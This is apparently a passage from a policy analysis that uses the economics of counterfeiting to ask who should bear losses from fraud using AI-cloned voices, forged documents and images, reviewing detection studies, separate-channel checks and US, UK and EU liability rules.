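In the model, the chance of spotting a fake depends on the ratio of effort to quality, so a fake that is twice as good takes twice the effort to detect equally often. If quality improves faster than effort rises, people check harder but catch a smaller share of the fakes. Quercioli and Smith prove that checking effort, quality and the share of fake notes all rise when counterfeiting costs fall. The detection rate falls if the cost of extra quality drops by a larger percentage than the total cost of production.

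In the model, the number of successful fakes can rise even while everyone is being more careful. Such a rise therefore doesn't necessarily show that people have become careless, which matters for deciding who should pay.

Colour scanners and printers made counterfeiting much cheaper in the 1990s. Quercioli and Smith used Secret Service records of 8.5 million fake notes found in circulation in the United States between 1995 and 2004, and 5.6 million that the authorities seized before they got that far. Digital methods took over within a few years, especially for smaller notes:

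| Fake notes found in circulation | Made digitally, 1995 | Made digitally, 1998 | Made digitally, 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 25.0% | 85.1% | 98.1% |
| $10 | 4.1% | 85.4% | 97.8% |
| $20 | 13.9% | 88.2% | 98.5% |
| $50 | 30.5% | 84.9% | 87.2% |
| $100 | 12.1% | 53.1% | 55.2% |

(The figures exclude fakes from Colombia.)

From 1970 to 1985, the authorities seized about 90% of counterfeit money before it circulated, but from 2000 to 2007 they seized only about 20%. For fives, tens and twenties, the ratio of seized to circulating fakes fell by 80% between 1995 and 1998. The number of fakes found in circulation, relative to genuine notes, rose by about a third from 1990.

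These changes fit the model, but they don't prove that people were checking harder and catching less, because nobody measured how hard people checked. A criminal who prints a few notes at home as needed also has no large stock for the police to seize, however careful cashiers are. Quercioli and Smith describe digital printing mainly as a fall in the fixed cost of counterfeiting, but in their model the detection rate is certain to fall only when extra quality becomes cheap. AI may be closer to that case, since with the right software a good voice clone probably costs little more to make than a bad one.

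The issuer can reduce counterfeiting in ways that recipients can't, by making notes easier to check or harder to copy. If checking becomes easier, the model predicts that people put in less effort, catch a larger share of fakes and face fewer of them. When Canada introduced multicoloured notes, which were harder to copy, in the 1970s, the rate of fakes found in circulation temporarily fell by between 93% and 99%, depending on the denomination.

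### Fakes that a recipient cannot pass on or spot

The father who hears his daughter's cloned voice and transfers €5,000 cannot unknowingly pass the fake on to someone else. The money is gone as soon as the transfer goes through, so d in the formula is 1. This doubles the expected loss compared with a d of 0.5 and gives him a stronger reason to check than a shop has. If that were the only difference, the counterfeit rule would suit cloned voices better than banknotes.

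But suppose the clone is so good that v stays near 0 however carefully he listens. His expected loss is then kD whatever he does, so he does best not to try. Raising the stake from €5,000 to €5 million doesn't change this, because listening harder still achieves nothing. Leaving the loss with him makes him pay but doesn't make him any better at checking.

Rogers argues in *The Basic Principle of Loss Allocation for Unauthorized Checks* that when nobody could have prevented a cheque loss, the payment system's providers should bear it, not its users. The counterfeit-note rule instead leaves the loss with the recipient, even for the "Supernote", a fake $100 note that, according to Quercioli and Smith, banks cannot detect.

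People who cannot spot a fake can still protect themselves by refusing anything that might be one. In 2001, counterfeiters in Windsor, Ontario, began circulating fake $100 notes, eventually about 70,000 of them. Soon after the press reported it, 15% of retailers between Windsor and Montréal put up signs refusing $50 or $100 notes, according to the Bank of Canada's *Information on the prevalence of counterfeiting in Canada* (2020). This protected the shops, but it also turned away customers with genuine notes. Similarly, a father who ignored every call for help would avoid voice-clone scams but would also fail to help his daughter in a real emergency.

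Sellers who cannot tell good money from bad may also pass the risk on through the terms they offer. In the model in *Counterfeit quality and verification in a monetary exchange* (Shao and Fung, 2016), uninformed sellers make the same offer to everyone, and buyers with fake money profit from it. Honest buyers would presumably get a worse deal as a result.

The father can, however, hang up and call his daughter on her usual number. This separate-channel check may work very well even if he cannot hear anything wrong with the voice. Suppose the call takes €2 worth of his time and always exposes a fake. If one such request in 1,000 is fake, the call saves him an expected €5 and is worth making. If only one in 10,000 is fake, it saves an expected 50 cents and isn't worth making, at least if he cares only about average losses. An urgent request for money from an unfamiliar number is probably much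 more likely to be fake than one in 1,000.

The recipient's position depends on whether any practical check works, and studies of how well people recognise synthetic voices cover only one kind of check, listening. It also depends on whether the recipient knows to check. In the model, people know how common fakes are, but someone who has never heard of voice cloning may assume there are none and see no reason to call to verify.

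### The cheapest cost avoider

If the recipient cannot prevent a loss, someone else may be able to. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who studied accidents, argued that losses should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented them at the lowest cost. That party will take precautions that cost less than the losses they prevent, and will otherwise accept the losses.

Gillette and Walt, in *Uniformity and Diversity in Payment Systems*, apply this idea to payments. They look for the party that can minimise the total cost of precautions and remaining losses, which is not necessarily the party that can perform a single check most cheaply.

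Suppose a bank's customers make 1,000 transfers in response to phone calls, and one of them is a €5,000 fraud. If customers make a €2 call to check each transfer, they spend €2,000 and prevent the fraud. Alternatively, the bank's software flags the 20 most unusual transfers and staff query each one at a cost of €10, or €200 in all. If this catches the fraud nine times out of ten, the expected remaining loss is €500, for a total of €700. The bank is the cheapest cost avoider, even though each of its checks costs five times as much as a customer's.

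If the software catches the fraud only half the time, the bank's total rises to €2,700, and the customers can avoid the loss more cheaply. Which side can do so at lower cost therefore depends on a detection rate that a court or legislature may not know and that changes as criminals adapt.

Gillette and Walt themselves point out several problems with the test, including that different parties may be best placed to prevent different parts of a loss. The father can call his daughter on the number he knows, and the receiving bank can see that the account was opened yesterday. If one of them bears the whole loss, the other has less reason to check.

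The party best placed to prevent losses today may also not be the one best placed to invent better ways of preventing them. Gillette and Walt cite "positive pay", a service in which a company tells its bank which cheques it has authorised so that the bank can spot unauthorised ones. They argue that banks developed this service because the banks would otherwise have paid for the fraud. Millions of separate customers would have found it hard to organise anything similar.

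A bank sees many frauds and can recognise a new trick, whereas most customers see only their own case. Customers may be able to take a precaution but need the bank to explain why it is necessary. Making the bank liable gives it a reason to warn them.

Public Citizen's *Should banks bear the burden of Zelle scams?* applies the test to authorised payment fraud on Zelle, an American service for sending money between bank accounts. Individuals can avoid some losses by being extremely careful, but even fairly careful people fall for scams, and one person's care does not protect anyone else. Fraudsters probably have to keep opening new accounts, so banks might block transfers to new accounts that fail a screening check. The post's author doubts that this would be prohibitively expensive but does not know the cost. Without that figure, the case that banks are the cheapest cost avoider is plausible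 but incomplete.

The existence of a rule doesn't prove that the party who pays is best able to prevent the loss. *Private Disordering* (Levitin 2011) argues that card networks often put fraud losses on the party least able to leave the network, even if that party can do little to prevent them. One might suspect something similar of the counterfeit rule, because it spares the central bank that issues the notes.

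### Spreading losses, reducing them and assigning them cheaply

Facciolo's *Unauthorized Payment Transactions and Who Should Bear the Losses* summarises a theory of payment losses that Robert Cooter and Edward Rubin published in 1987. They wanted the law to spread losses and assign them cheaply, as well as reducing them.

They concluded that a bank should bear the whole loss if only the bank can reduce it. If the customer can also help reduce it, they would divide the loss by a fixed rule, with a fairly low limit on the customer's share and no investigation of who had been careless. They were writing about invalid payments, such as those on forged cheques, so extending their conclusion to a payment that the customer made needs further argument.

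If a bank spreads a $40,000 loss among a million customers, each pays four cents. The objection is that careful customers then pay for careless ones. Gillette and Walt think customers would want to share risks they all face about equally, but might not want to insure the carelessness of a few. On that view, spreading the loss makes most sense for fakes that would deceive almost anyone.

Businesses can spread losses without a refund scheme. The Bank of Canada calculates that a grocer with a profit margin of 1% to 2% must sell $5,000 to $10,000 worth of goods to make up for one fake $100 note. Over time such losses raise prices, so customers share them. A pensioner who loses $40,000 to fraud can't pass the loss on in this way.

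Making people pay for losses reduces those losses only if they respond by taking useful precautions. Facciolo doubts that individuals and small businesses can do much about online fraud. He describes an experiment in which researchers removed security signs from a bank's website and watched whether people still logged in. Two subtle clues made no significant difference. A blunt warning page stopped 55% of those using their own accounts, compared with 47% and 29% in two groups that were playing a role. People were somewhat more careful with their own accounts, but many ignored even an explicit warning.

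Gillette and Walt argued in 2008 that customers had already heard plenty about identity theft, and that those who still fell for scam emails inspired more disbelief than sympathy. That argument depends on the fake having visible faults, so it is much weaker when the fake imitates a familiar voice.

Disputes over carelessness are expensive, as the cheque rules show. Rubin argues in *The Code, the Consumer, and the Institutional Structure of the Common Law* that relying on private lawsuits often stops consumers from suing at all, and that merchants generally outspend those who do. A fixed rule for who bears the loss avoids much of this.

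The counterfeit rule avoids the expense of investigating each loss, but it treats a careful shop the same as one that accepted "MovieMoney". That is tolerable when the loss is €50, but when it is $40,000, it may be worth spending a few hundred dollars to find out what happened.

### Why a refund for a fake note differs from a refund for fraud

Central banks have a more direct reason not to refund counterfeits. The Bank of Canada says refunds would act as an incentive and inevitably lead to more counterfeiting.

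Suppose a central bank paid €50 for every fake €50 note that anyone handed in. A counterfeiter could print a note for €1, say it came from a customer, and make €49. The fake would not have to be good, because the bank would be paying for it as a fake. Even a 10% refund would bring in €5. The bank could not easily tell the counterfeiter from an honest shopkeeper, since both would hand in a fake note and neither could prove where it came from.

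The Bank of Portugal took the risk of exchanging fake notes for genuine ones in 1925, but for less than three weeks. A permanent offer to do so would give criminals a lasting market for their fakes.

The formula also shows the moral hazard in India's scheme. If the central bank refunds half the value of a fake, the recipient loses D/2 instead of D, so less checking is worthwhile. If it refunds the full value, no checking is worthwhile. Counterfeiters could then pass more fakes in shops, in addition to any they cashed at the bank.

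A refund to a fraud victim works differently because it goes to someone who actually lost the money. When the father's bank refunds his €5,000, the fraudster already has the original €5,000 and gets nothing more. Records of the amount, the time and the receiving account also let the bank confirm that real money left the father's account. In an earlier affidavit, the Bank of Canada itself contrasted holders of fake notes with victims of credit-card fraud, whom card issuers usually protect if the victims have followed the rules.

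The exception is first-party fraud, a false claim by someone who pretends to be a victim. Suppose the father sends €5,000 to an accomplice, tells his bank that a cloned voice deceived him, and gets a refund. Together they have €10,000. This is very close to cashing a counterfeit note at the bank. The payment record proves that the transfer took place, but not that anyone was deceived, and the father could use AI to fake a recording of the call. Still, the accomplice needs an account to receive the money, and the bank where it is held may be able to identify them.

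Moral hazard is a separate problem because it can affect genuine victims. How serious it is depends on what care can achieve. If even careful listening would not expose a cloned voice, then listening less carefully because a refund is available does no harm, but the refund might also make people less willing to call back to check who called.

Leaving victims with a small part of the loss could preserve most of that incentive. Suppose again that calling back costs €2 and that one request in 100 is fake. A customer who bears the first €200 of any loss breaks even on the call, so a slightly higher limit makes calling worthwhile without exposing the customer to the full €5,000 loss. This supports Cooter and Rubin's low limit, provided that people know about the risk and the limit.

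Customers have some reason to be careful even when they are entitled to a full refund. Mann notes in *Making Sense of Payments Policy in the Information Age* that they may dislike the trouble of reversing a payment, doubt that the bank will pay, or not know that they are protected.

Facciolo cites survey data that hint at some moral hazard. Among American households hit by credit-card misuse, 43% found out from someone else or when something went wrong, for example through a call about an unpaid bill. For misuse of other existing accounts, such as bank accounts, the figure was 26%. Facciolo suggests that people may watch those accounts more closely because the accounts have less legal protection. But money missing from a bank account is also easier to notice than an extra item on a card bill, so the comparison is weak evidence.

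### Six conditions for leaving the loss with the recipient

The following test is an inference from the economics of counterfeiting and the older law on forgeries, not an established legal standard. The case for leaving a loss with the recipient is strongest when all six of these conditions hold.

1. **The recipient can check before accepting.** A shop can examine a note while the customer is still at the till. The check may use another channel, such as a phone call, but it has to work on the fakes that people actually meet.
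2. **Checking is cheap for the stake.** A glance is cheap enough for a €50 note, and a five-minute call is cheap enough for an $8,000 cheque. A laboratory test would be too expensive for either.
3. **The loss is small and bounded.** A shop that accepts one fake €50 note cannot lose more than €50 on it. A person on a convincing phone call can lose everything in the account and may borrow more.
4. **The recipient deals often enough to learn and to spread losses.** A cashier handles thousands of notes and gets to know how they feel, and the shop can treat the occasional fake as a business expense. Most people get little practice with cloned voices and have nobody to share the loss with.
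5. **A refund would reward the forger.** This is true of banknotes because anyone can hand one in. It is true of fraud refunds only to the extent that people can get away with false claims.
6. **The issuer has its own reasons to improve security.** Otherwise, leaving the loss with recipients would let the issuer neglect a problem that only it can fix. The Bank of Canada pays nothing to holders of fakes, but it spent almost $20 million developing a series of polymer notes that cost 23 cents each to make, compared with 10 cents for the paper notes they replaced. It needs the public to trust its notes. Fakes also displace genuine currency and so reduce seigniorage, the government's profit from issuing money, as *Counterfeiting*, a Bank of Canada paper, explains. Nobody issues a human voice, so a cloned voice has no issuer with similar reasons to act.

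The consequences depend on which condition fails. In Portugal in 1925, leaving the loss with holders would have punished them without preventing anything. The seller with the fake cashier's cheque could easily have checked with the bank, but might sell one car in ten years and be unable to afford an $8,000 loss. Making that seller pay encourages others to call the bank, if they hear about it. Capping the seller's share could keep much of that incentive and do less harm to those who never thought to call.

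## Whether a recipient can detect an AI-generated voice, document or image

The first of the six conditions for leaving a loss with the recipient is that the recipient can check the item before accepting it. Researchers test this by mixing real and AI-generated items and asking people to tell them apart. The hit rate is the share of fakes people call fake, and the false-alarm rate is the share of real items they call fake.

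You need both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate to judge a result. Someone who calls every voice fake has a hit rate of 100% but can't tell fake voices from real ones. People who flag fakes and real items equally often do no better than chance. The formula for banknotes left out false alarms, which do little harm when the customer has another note to offer. A false alarm about a voice can do a great deal of harm, for example if a father hangs up on his daughter when she really is calling after a car accident.

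### Voices

For *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Barrington, Cooper and Farid cloned the voices of 220 US residents with ElevenLabs, a commercial service that costs as little as $5 a month. They played short clips, half of them clones, to 300 listeners, who caught 60.8% of the clones and wrongly flagged 32.6% of the real voices. The listeners did clearly better than chance, but a cashier with the same error rates would accept about four in ten counterfeit notes and refuse about a third of the genuine ones.

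A separate group of 304 people heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both, without being told that some of the voices were artificial. They mistook a clone for the person it imitated about 80% of the time, while the typical listener confused two similar-sounding real people in only 11% of pairs. This task is closer to the father's, since he wants to know whether the caller is his daughter.

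Unlike the listeners, he knows her voice, but that may help less than expected. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants correctly recognised a clone of the voice of a university professor they knew in only 37% of cases.

The largest listening study, *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), used an online game to collect 35,532 judgements from 1,768 players. They heard one clip at a time and learned after each answer whether they were right. About half the clips were real, and the fakes came from 138 systems. Players caught 71.2% of the fakes and mistook 35.9% of the real clips for fakes. They caught only 61.3% of the fakes made with commercial voice generators, which a criminal can easily use.

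Practice improved players' accuracy slightly, from 67% of clips in their first five rounds to 71% after more than fifteen, and then they stopped improving. Few people get this much practice with fake calls, or find out afterwards which calls were genuine.

In a similar game in 2021, players caught 72.9% of the fakes and wrongly flagged only 27.3% of the real clips. Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more suspicious of real speech. Differences in the recordings may explain part of the change, because some of the real speech in the later game came from collections that did not exist in 2021. But if Müller and Choong are right, warning people about voice cloning could make them reject more genuine calls without catching more fakes.

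*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could tell AI-generated voices from human ones in the openings of scam calls, such as a warning from a bank. Twenty-two people heard eight AI-generated and eight human recordings of the same scripts and classified 37.5% correctly. The score is below the 50% expected from guessing because the researchers counted "unsure" as a wrong answer. A separate analysis that allowed for bias found almost no ability to tell the two apart. Listeners often took pauses and "ums" as signs of a human speaker, but the researchers had written these into the scripts for both. The nine people with security training still got an average of 9.6 of the 16 clips wrong. With so few listeners and only two human speakers, the study is weak evidence about people in general, but it suggests that a scam script doesn't make a fake voice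 easier to detect.

In most of these experiments, people knew they were listening for fakes, and about half the clips were fake. Someone who answers the phone at work has no such warning. But they can ask the caller questions, and may notice that the story makes no sense even if the voice is perfect.

### Faces, video and photographs

Results for faces depend heavily on which images the researchers choose. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026), 1,664 people each viewed 20 portraits from a pool of 70 real photographs and 140 AI-generated ones. They got 85.2% right on average, but someone who always answered "AI" would have scored about 67% if the portraits they saw matched the pool's mix. Among people using phones, accuracy fell by 0.6 percentage points per year of age, or 24 points between a 25-year-old and a 65-year-old.

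By contrast, *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) reports that 165 users averaged 54% accuracy, barely better than guessing. Pavão deliberately chose difficult images. A criminal can do the same by generating twenty portraits and using the most convincing one.

Some people detect AI-generated images better than others, and seeing examples can help. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) found that 283 people with exceptional face-recognition skills were better than 381 ordinary participants at spotting synthetic faces. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), participants initially caught 58% of AI images of everyday scenes and 40% of more sensitive ones, and wrongly flagged about 20% of the real images in both categories. Seeing a few examples raised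 the overall share of AI images they caught by about 14 percentage points, without increasing false alarms.

Photographs of damaged goods matter for refunds and insurance claims. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) showed 136 lay people ten real photographs and ten AI-generated ones of things like dented cars, spoiled food and receipts. The participants identified 65.4% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 35.8% of the real photographs.

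Detection rates varied widely between generators. People caught 93% of the images from Qwen-Image-Plus, the easiest to detect, but only 48.5% of those from Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image. Tan and colleagues call the lower figure indistinguishable from chance, since a coin toss would catch half. But people flagged real photographs less often than they flagged Gemini's images, so a flag was still slight evidence of a fake, though far too weak to decide a claim on.

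Looking longer did not help. The fastest fifth of the answers took about 12 seconds and were right 72% of the time, while the slowest fifth took about two minutes and were right 61% of the time. People probably spent longest on the hardest images. Still, the extra time brought little benefit, and the counterfeit-note rule relies on people detecting more fakes when they check more carefully.

Evidence on video is older and more mixed. Barrington and colleagues cite some studies in which people did only slightly better than chance at telling real videos of people talking from fake ones. They also cite a large study in which people correctly classified at least 80% of political speeches. Many viewers already know the politicians, though, and watching a recorded speech is different from taking part in a live video call with a fake manager.

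### Receipts, bank statements and identity papers

A reviewer can check whether a document's names, numbers and sums are consistent, as well as whether it looks right. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GPT4o-Receipt*, asked 30 people to rate the realism of 935 AI-generated receipts and 300 real ones. If a rating of three or less out of five counts as calling a receipt fake, the raters caught 77% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 12% of the real receipts. But the raters never said whether they thought a receipt was fake, and a different cut-off would change both rates.

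That test used images made with GPT-4o and a related OpenAI model. Fakes made with OpenAI's later GPT-Image-2 appear to be much harder to detect. ChannelNews' *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds But Can't Detect Them, Researchers Warn* reports that researchers used GPT-Image-2 to replace small parts, such as a date or a total, of more than 3,000 receipts and forms. People identified the fakes 50.1% of the time.

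Accountants may be more confident than this justifies. In an article by the professional body ICAEW on expenses fraud, one practitioner says they have yet to see an AI-generated receipt that would fool them. But they would have taken any receipt that did fool them for a real one.

Experienced reviewers did badly in a small test reported in *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (Ren, Shen and colleagues, 2026). AI agents replaced the holder's name, address and identifying numbers on 47 genuine bank statements, payslips and tax forms, producing 134 forged files for three fictitious loan applicants. Three freelancers with underwriting or loan-processing experience each reviewed one applicant's files without being told that they were forged.

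The reviewers returned 132 judgements, and only 14 of them (10.6%) raised a concern that pointed to an actual change. All 14 involved numbers that did not match, such as an account number that differed between two parts of a statement. Several times, a reviewer thought a page looked edited, but the genuine original looked the same.

Reviewers caught 9 of the 23 files whose numbers contradicted each other within the document, 5 of the 78 that contradicted only another document, and none of the 31 without a contradiction. A more careful forger could have removed the contradictions that gave the files away. But the reviewers earned only $25 or $30 for checking more than 40 files each, and a lender with its own money at stake might look harder. Every file was forged, so the test could not measure how often reviewers would flag a genuine document as fake. Ren and colleagues work for Scam.ai, which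 sells document-fraud detection.

Identity documents are harder to forge completely. Vinogradov (2026), in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, tested publicly available image generators and found that they copy the general appearance of an identity document but not its structural and forensic features. A bank that examines those features should therefore be better able to detect a fake than a landlord who receives a photo of a passport by email and knows only roughly what one looks like.

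| Study | Who judged what | Fakes caught | Real items wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | 300 people, cloned voices | 60.8% | 32.6% |
| Müller and Choong | 1,768 people, synthetic voices | 71.2% | 35.9% |
| Tan and colleagues | 136 people, evidence photographs | 65.4% | 35.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 30 people, receipts | 77.0% (inferred) | 12.0% (inferred) |
| Ren and colleagues | 3 loan reviewers, financial documents | 10.6% | not measured |

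### How well detection software works outside the laboratory

Software can pick up traces that people cannot hear. Müller and Choong ran their own detector on the clips in their game, and it classified 94.5% correctly, while the players classified 68.7% correctly. But the detector's accuracy fell to about 84% on fakes from systems that generate speech much as a language model generates text.

Researchers usually measure detection software by its equal error rate. The software gives each clip a score, and a threshold determines which scores count as fake. At one threshold, the share of fakes it misses equals the share of real clips it wrongly flags, and that share is the equal error rate. A rate of 50% is no better than guessing.

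*Benchmarking Fake Voice Detection in the Fake Voice Generation Arms Race* (2025) reports equal error rates below 2% for the best detectors on a standard set of test recordings. On one newer family of voice generators, the best detector's rate was 24%. On another, many detectors had rates above 60%, which means that they tended to score the fakes as more genuine than real speech. Detectors learn the traces that known generators leave, and a new generator may not leave the same ones.

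Phone and internet calls also make it harder to tell a fake voice from a real one because they compress the sound. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that the strongest compression with common audio formats raised a detector's error rate from 0.34% to 7.97% on one set of recordings and from 8.28% to 25.13% on another. Light compression made hardly any difference. *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports the same pattern for several detectors. Compression can make real speech look artificial to a detector and can also hide the traces of a fake.

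Detectors for images have similar problems. Tan and colleagues also tested four general-purpose AI models from late 2025 on their photographs. None of the models flagged a real photograph as fake, but on average they caught only 5.9% of the fakes from Gemini-3-Pro-Image. A photograph that such a model flags is very probably fake, but you learn almost nothing when the model doesn't flag one. The vendor Scam AI reports that detectors of face swaps in videos and images score more than 30 points lower on fakes from commercial face-swapping tools than on academic tests, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

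Software detects fakes best when they contain a mistake it can check. In the receipt study, the AI model Claude Sonnet 4 caught 97.2% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 7% of the real receipts. It did this well largely because the items on most fake receipts did not add up to the stated total. That advantage will shrink as generators get better at arithmetic. Another model, Grok 4, caught nearly every fake, but only because it also flagged 90% of the real receipts.

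Whoever decides a dispute about a loss may need an explanation as well as a score. *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (2026) points out that someone in a fraud investigation has to explain why a recording is fake, and the internal workings of a neural network do not provide that explanation. Most detection software analyses a recording afterwards, according to Barrington and colleagues, but the father needs to know during the call.

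### What an alert is worth when fakes are rare

Most of the alerts from even a very good detector are false if nearly all calls are genuine. Suppose 1 call in 10,000 uses a fake voice, and a detector catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of genuine calls. Out of a million calls, 100 are fake, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 genuine calls. Of its 10,094 alerts, 95 are correct, or about 1 in 106.

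People's suspicions are much less reliable. A listener who thought a call was fake would be correct about once in 5,400 times, given the hit and false-alarm rates that Barrington and colleagues measured.

An alert that is wrong 105 times out of 106 can justify a phone call, even though it is a poor reason to block a payment. When one request in 10,000 was fake, the father's €2 call to his daughter was not worth making. After an alert, the chance of a fake rises to about 1 in 106, so calling about a €5,000 request saves an expected €47.

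Running the detector only on suspicious calls also helps. If 1 in 100 urgent requests for money is fake, about half of the same detector's alerts are correct. Whether to blame a bank or a customer for ignoring a warning should therefore depend on how often such warnings are right and how much time or money it would have taken to follow that one up.

Following up on alerts takes a lot of a bank's staff time because there are so many of them. Jagtiani and colleagues describe a hypothetical regional bank with 800 alerts a day, each taking 15 minutes to review. That is 200 hours of work a day, and about 90% of the alerts turn out to be false.

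### Checking through another channel

As generators improve, it gets harder to detect a fake by inspecting the voice or document itself. A recipient can instead contact the real person or issuer through a separate channel and ask whether the request or document came from them. This check exposes even a perfect clone of a daughter's voice, because it does not depend on the quality of the fake.

A second channel used to confirm a request has to be outside the fraudster's control. In the fraud on the engineering firm Arup, an employee joined a video call on which the faces and voices matched those of his colleagues. Several people seemed to confirm the request, but the fraudsters controlled the whole call, so none of the confirmations was independent.

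The simplest such check is to call back on a number you already have. If the daughter knows nothing about an accident, the request was fake. If she confirms it, the request is almost certainly real, unless a criminal has taken over her phone number. The check takes a few minutes. It fails if the father uses a number the caller gave him, and he may never make the call if the caller says there is no time or begs him not to tell anyone.

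Checking the story is harder when the daughter doesn't answer. A fraudster can prepare for this by saying that she has lost her phone, which also explains the unfamiliar number. The father may then take her silence as support for the story, although she would be just as likely to miss his call if she were in a cinema. He can try her partner or a friend, or contact the hospital or police station she is supposed to be calling from. If nobody can confirm the story, he has to choose between waiting and taking the risk.

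A family can agree in advance, ideally in person, on a code word that anyone who calls for money has to say. This takes one conversation, and it works even if the daughter really has lost her phone. But she might forget the word if she is frightened, and a father who is convinced that she is hurt might not insist on it. The word also proves only that the caller knows it, so it stops working if the family shares it in a chat that a criminal can read, or if the father says it first and asks whether it is right.

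Before a transfer, a bank can compare the name the customer entered with the name on the receiving account and warn the customer if they differ. This takes seconds and works at night, when nobody can reach the supposed sender of the request. It helps against a fake invoice that combines a real supplier's name with a criminal's account number. But a match proves only who holds the account, not that the story is true. Criminals using a cloned voice can tell the father to pay a "lawyer" and give him the account holder's real name as the lawyer's. They can also warn him that the names won't match and tell him to continue anyway.

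The recipient of a document can check it with the issuer. Ren and colleagues suggest that lenders obtain issuer-confirmed records, or account information through a trusted channel, when they need to be confident of a document's origin. If a bank confirms the balance on a statement, the lender doesn't have to judge whether the PDF looks genuine. The lender usually needs the applicant's consent and may have to wait days. As with a cashier's cheque, the lender needs a phone number from a source other than the document, and even an independent number doesn't help if the fraudster set up the supposed employer. A shop may also be unable to confirm a receipt for a small purchase made three months ago.

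Signed provenance data attaches the issuer's confirmation to the file. Under the C2PA standard, a camera or program can add a cryptographically signed record of how an image was made and edited. A valid signature shows who signed the record and that neither the record nor the image has been altered since. It does not show that the scene is what the sender says it is, because somebody can use a signing camera to photograph a fake receipt.

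The data is easy to read with the right software, but The Decoder, a technology news site, points out that people need a special tool and that users may be able to strip the data out. Most genuine photographs have no such record, so an insurer that rejected every photo without one would turn away many honest customers. A signed image file also does not help the father judge a voice on the phone.

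These checks take more time than a fraudster wants to allow, so it helps to decide on them before the call comes. An employee who must call back about every new account number does not have to tell the managing director that they doubt him. Banks can also slow down risky payments, which Jagtiani and colleagues argue could prevent more losses than trying to predict fraud perfectly in real time. A delay of a few hours gives the father time to reach his daughter, though it would hurt her if she really needed the money at once.

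### Who does for a voice what a central bank does for a note?

A central bank designs its notes so that recipients can check them. The ECB tells people to feel, look at and tilt a euro note, which takes no special equipment. Euro-area central banks also test machines that check notes, and the ECB publishes lists of those that pass. When new counterfeits appear, the ECB's Counterfeit Analysis Centre collects technical information about them and shares it with the police.

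Central banks also make notes harder to copy. A group of more than 35 central banks and note-printing authorities developed a system that stops equipment and software from capturing or reproducing images of protected notes. Makers of the equipment and software adopted it voluntarily.

Nobody does all this for a human voice. The daughter did not design hers to be hard to copy and cannot add a watermark to it. The developer of a voice generator can mark the speech that its own product creates, but that mark identifies the fake, whereas a banknote's security features identify the genuine note and make any note without them suspect. A criminal can choose a generator that does not add a mark. If most real speech is unmarked too, the recipient learns very little from the absence of a mark.

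A camera maker could act more like a banknote issuer by signing each photograph when somebody takes it. The developer of an image generator can instead help by recognising the generator's output. OpenAI says it has developed an internal tool for tracking whether its GPT-4o model made an image, according to The Decoder. The tool resembles the Bank of Georgia's register of its own notes, which a depositor could not consult. The tool would help an insurer only if OpenAI answered the insurer's questions, and only with images from OpenAI's own model.

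The issuers of bank statements and payslips could sign these documents or confirm them on request, but they have less reason to do so than a central bank has to protect its notes. A lender that accepts a forged statement loses the money, while the bank named on it would have to pay for a checking service that mainly benefits others.

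## Who bears the loss when a consumer is deceived into paying

Suppose the father gets a call in his daughter's voice. The caller says she has injured someone in a car accident and needs 9,000 for a lawyer at once. He uses his banking app to send the money to a stranger's account at another bank in the same country. The payment is in dollars, pounds or euros, depending on where he lives. An hour later he reaches his daughter, who knows nothing about an accident. By then the account is empty, and nobody can find the fraudster.

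Whether the father can get his money back from a bank depends on where he lives and on small details of the fraud. The table shows who bears the 9,000 loss in three versions of the story.

| What happens | United States | United Kingdom | EU, current law | EU, planned regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The father pays after a call in his daughter's voice | Father | The two banks, except for up to £100 | Father | Father, unless his bank had good reason to suspect fraud and did not suspend the payment |
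| The father pays after a call that appears to come from his bank's number | Father | The two banks, except for up to £100 | Father | His bank |
| The caller tricks him into revealing his codes and makes the transfer | His bank, except for up to $50 | His bank, except for up to £35 | His bank, except for up to €50 | His bank, except for up to €50 |

(The table assumes that the father reports the fraud promptly and, in the UK and the EU, that he was not grossly negligent. The US entry for stolen codes assumes that the transfer was not a wire.)

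### United States: who initiated the transfer

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act (EFTA) of 1978 protects American consumers against unauthorised electronic transfers from their accounts, and a federal rule called Regulation E sets out the detailed requirements. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit from it.

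A consumer who reports a lost or stolen card or code within two business days of finding out bears at most $50. After that, the limit rises to $500. If an unauthorised transfer appears on a statement and the consumer doesn't report it within 60 days, they bear the full loss from later transfers that a timely report would have prevented. Carelessness does not raise these limits, so someone who writes a PIN on a debit card still loses at most $50 if they report the theft in time.

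None of this helps the father, who bears the whole $9,000 loss because he initiated the transfer himself. He would also bear it if the caller had pretended to be his bank. Thoelcke (2026), in *Banks Say You Authorized It*, gives the example of a supposed fraud department that persuades a customer to move $10,000 into a "safe" account. The customer loses the money because they approved the transfer.

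Suppose the caller instead talks the father into reading out his login details and a text-message code, then makes the transfer from another computer. The official commentary on Regulation E treats this transfer as unauthorised because the caller obtained the means of access by fraud. The father bears $50 of the loss and the bank bears $8,950. Yet the caller deceived him just as thoroughly, and he was arguably more careless, since banks constantly tell customers not to share their codes.

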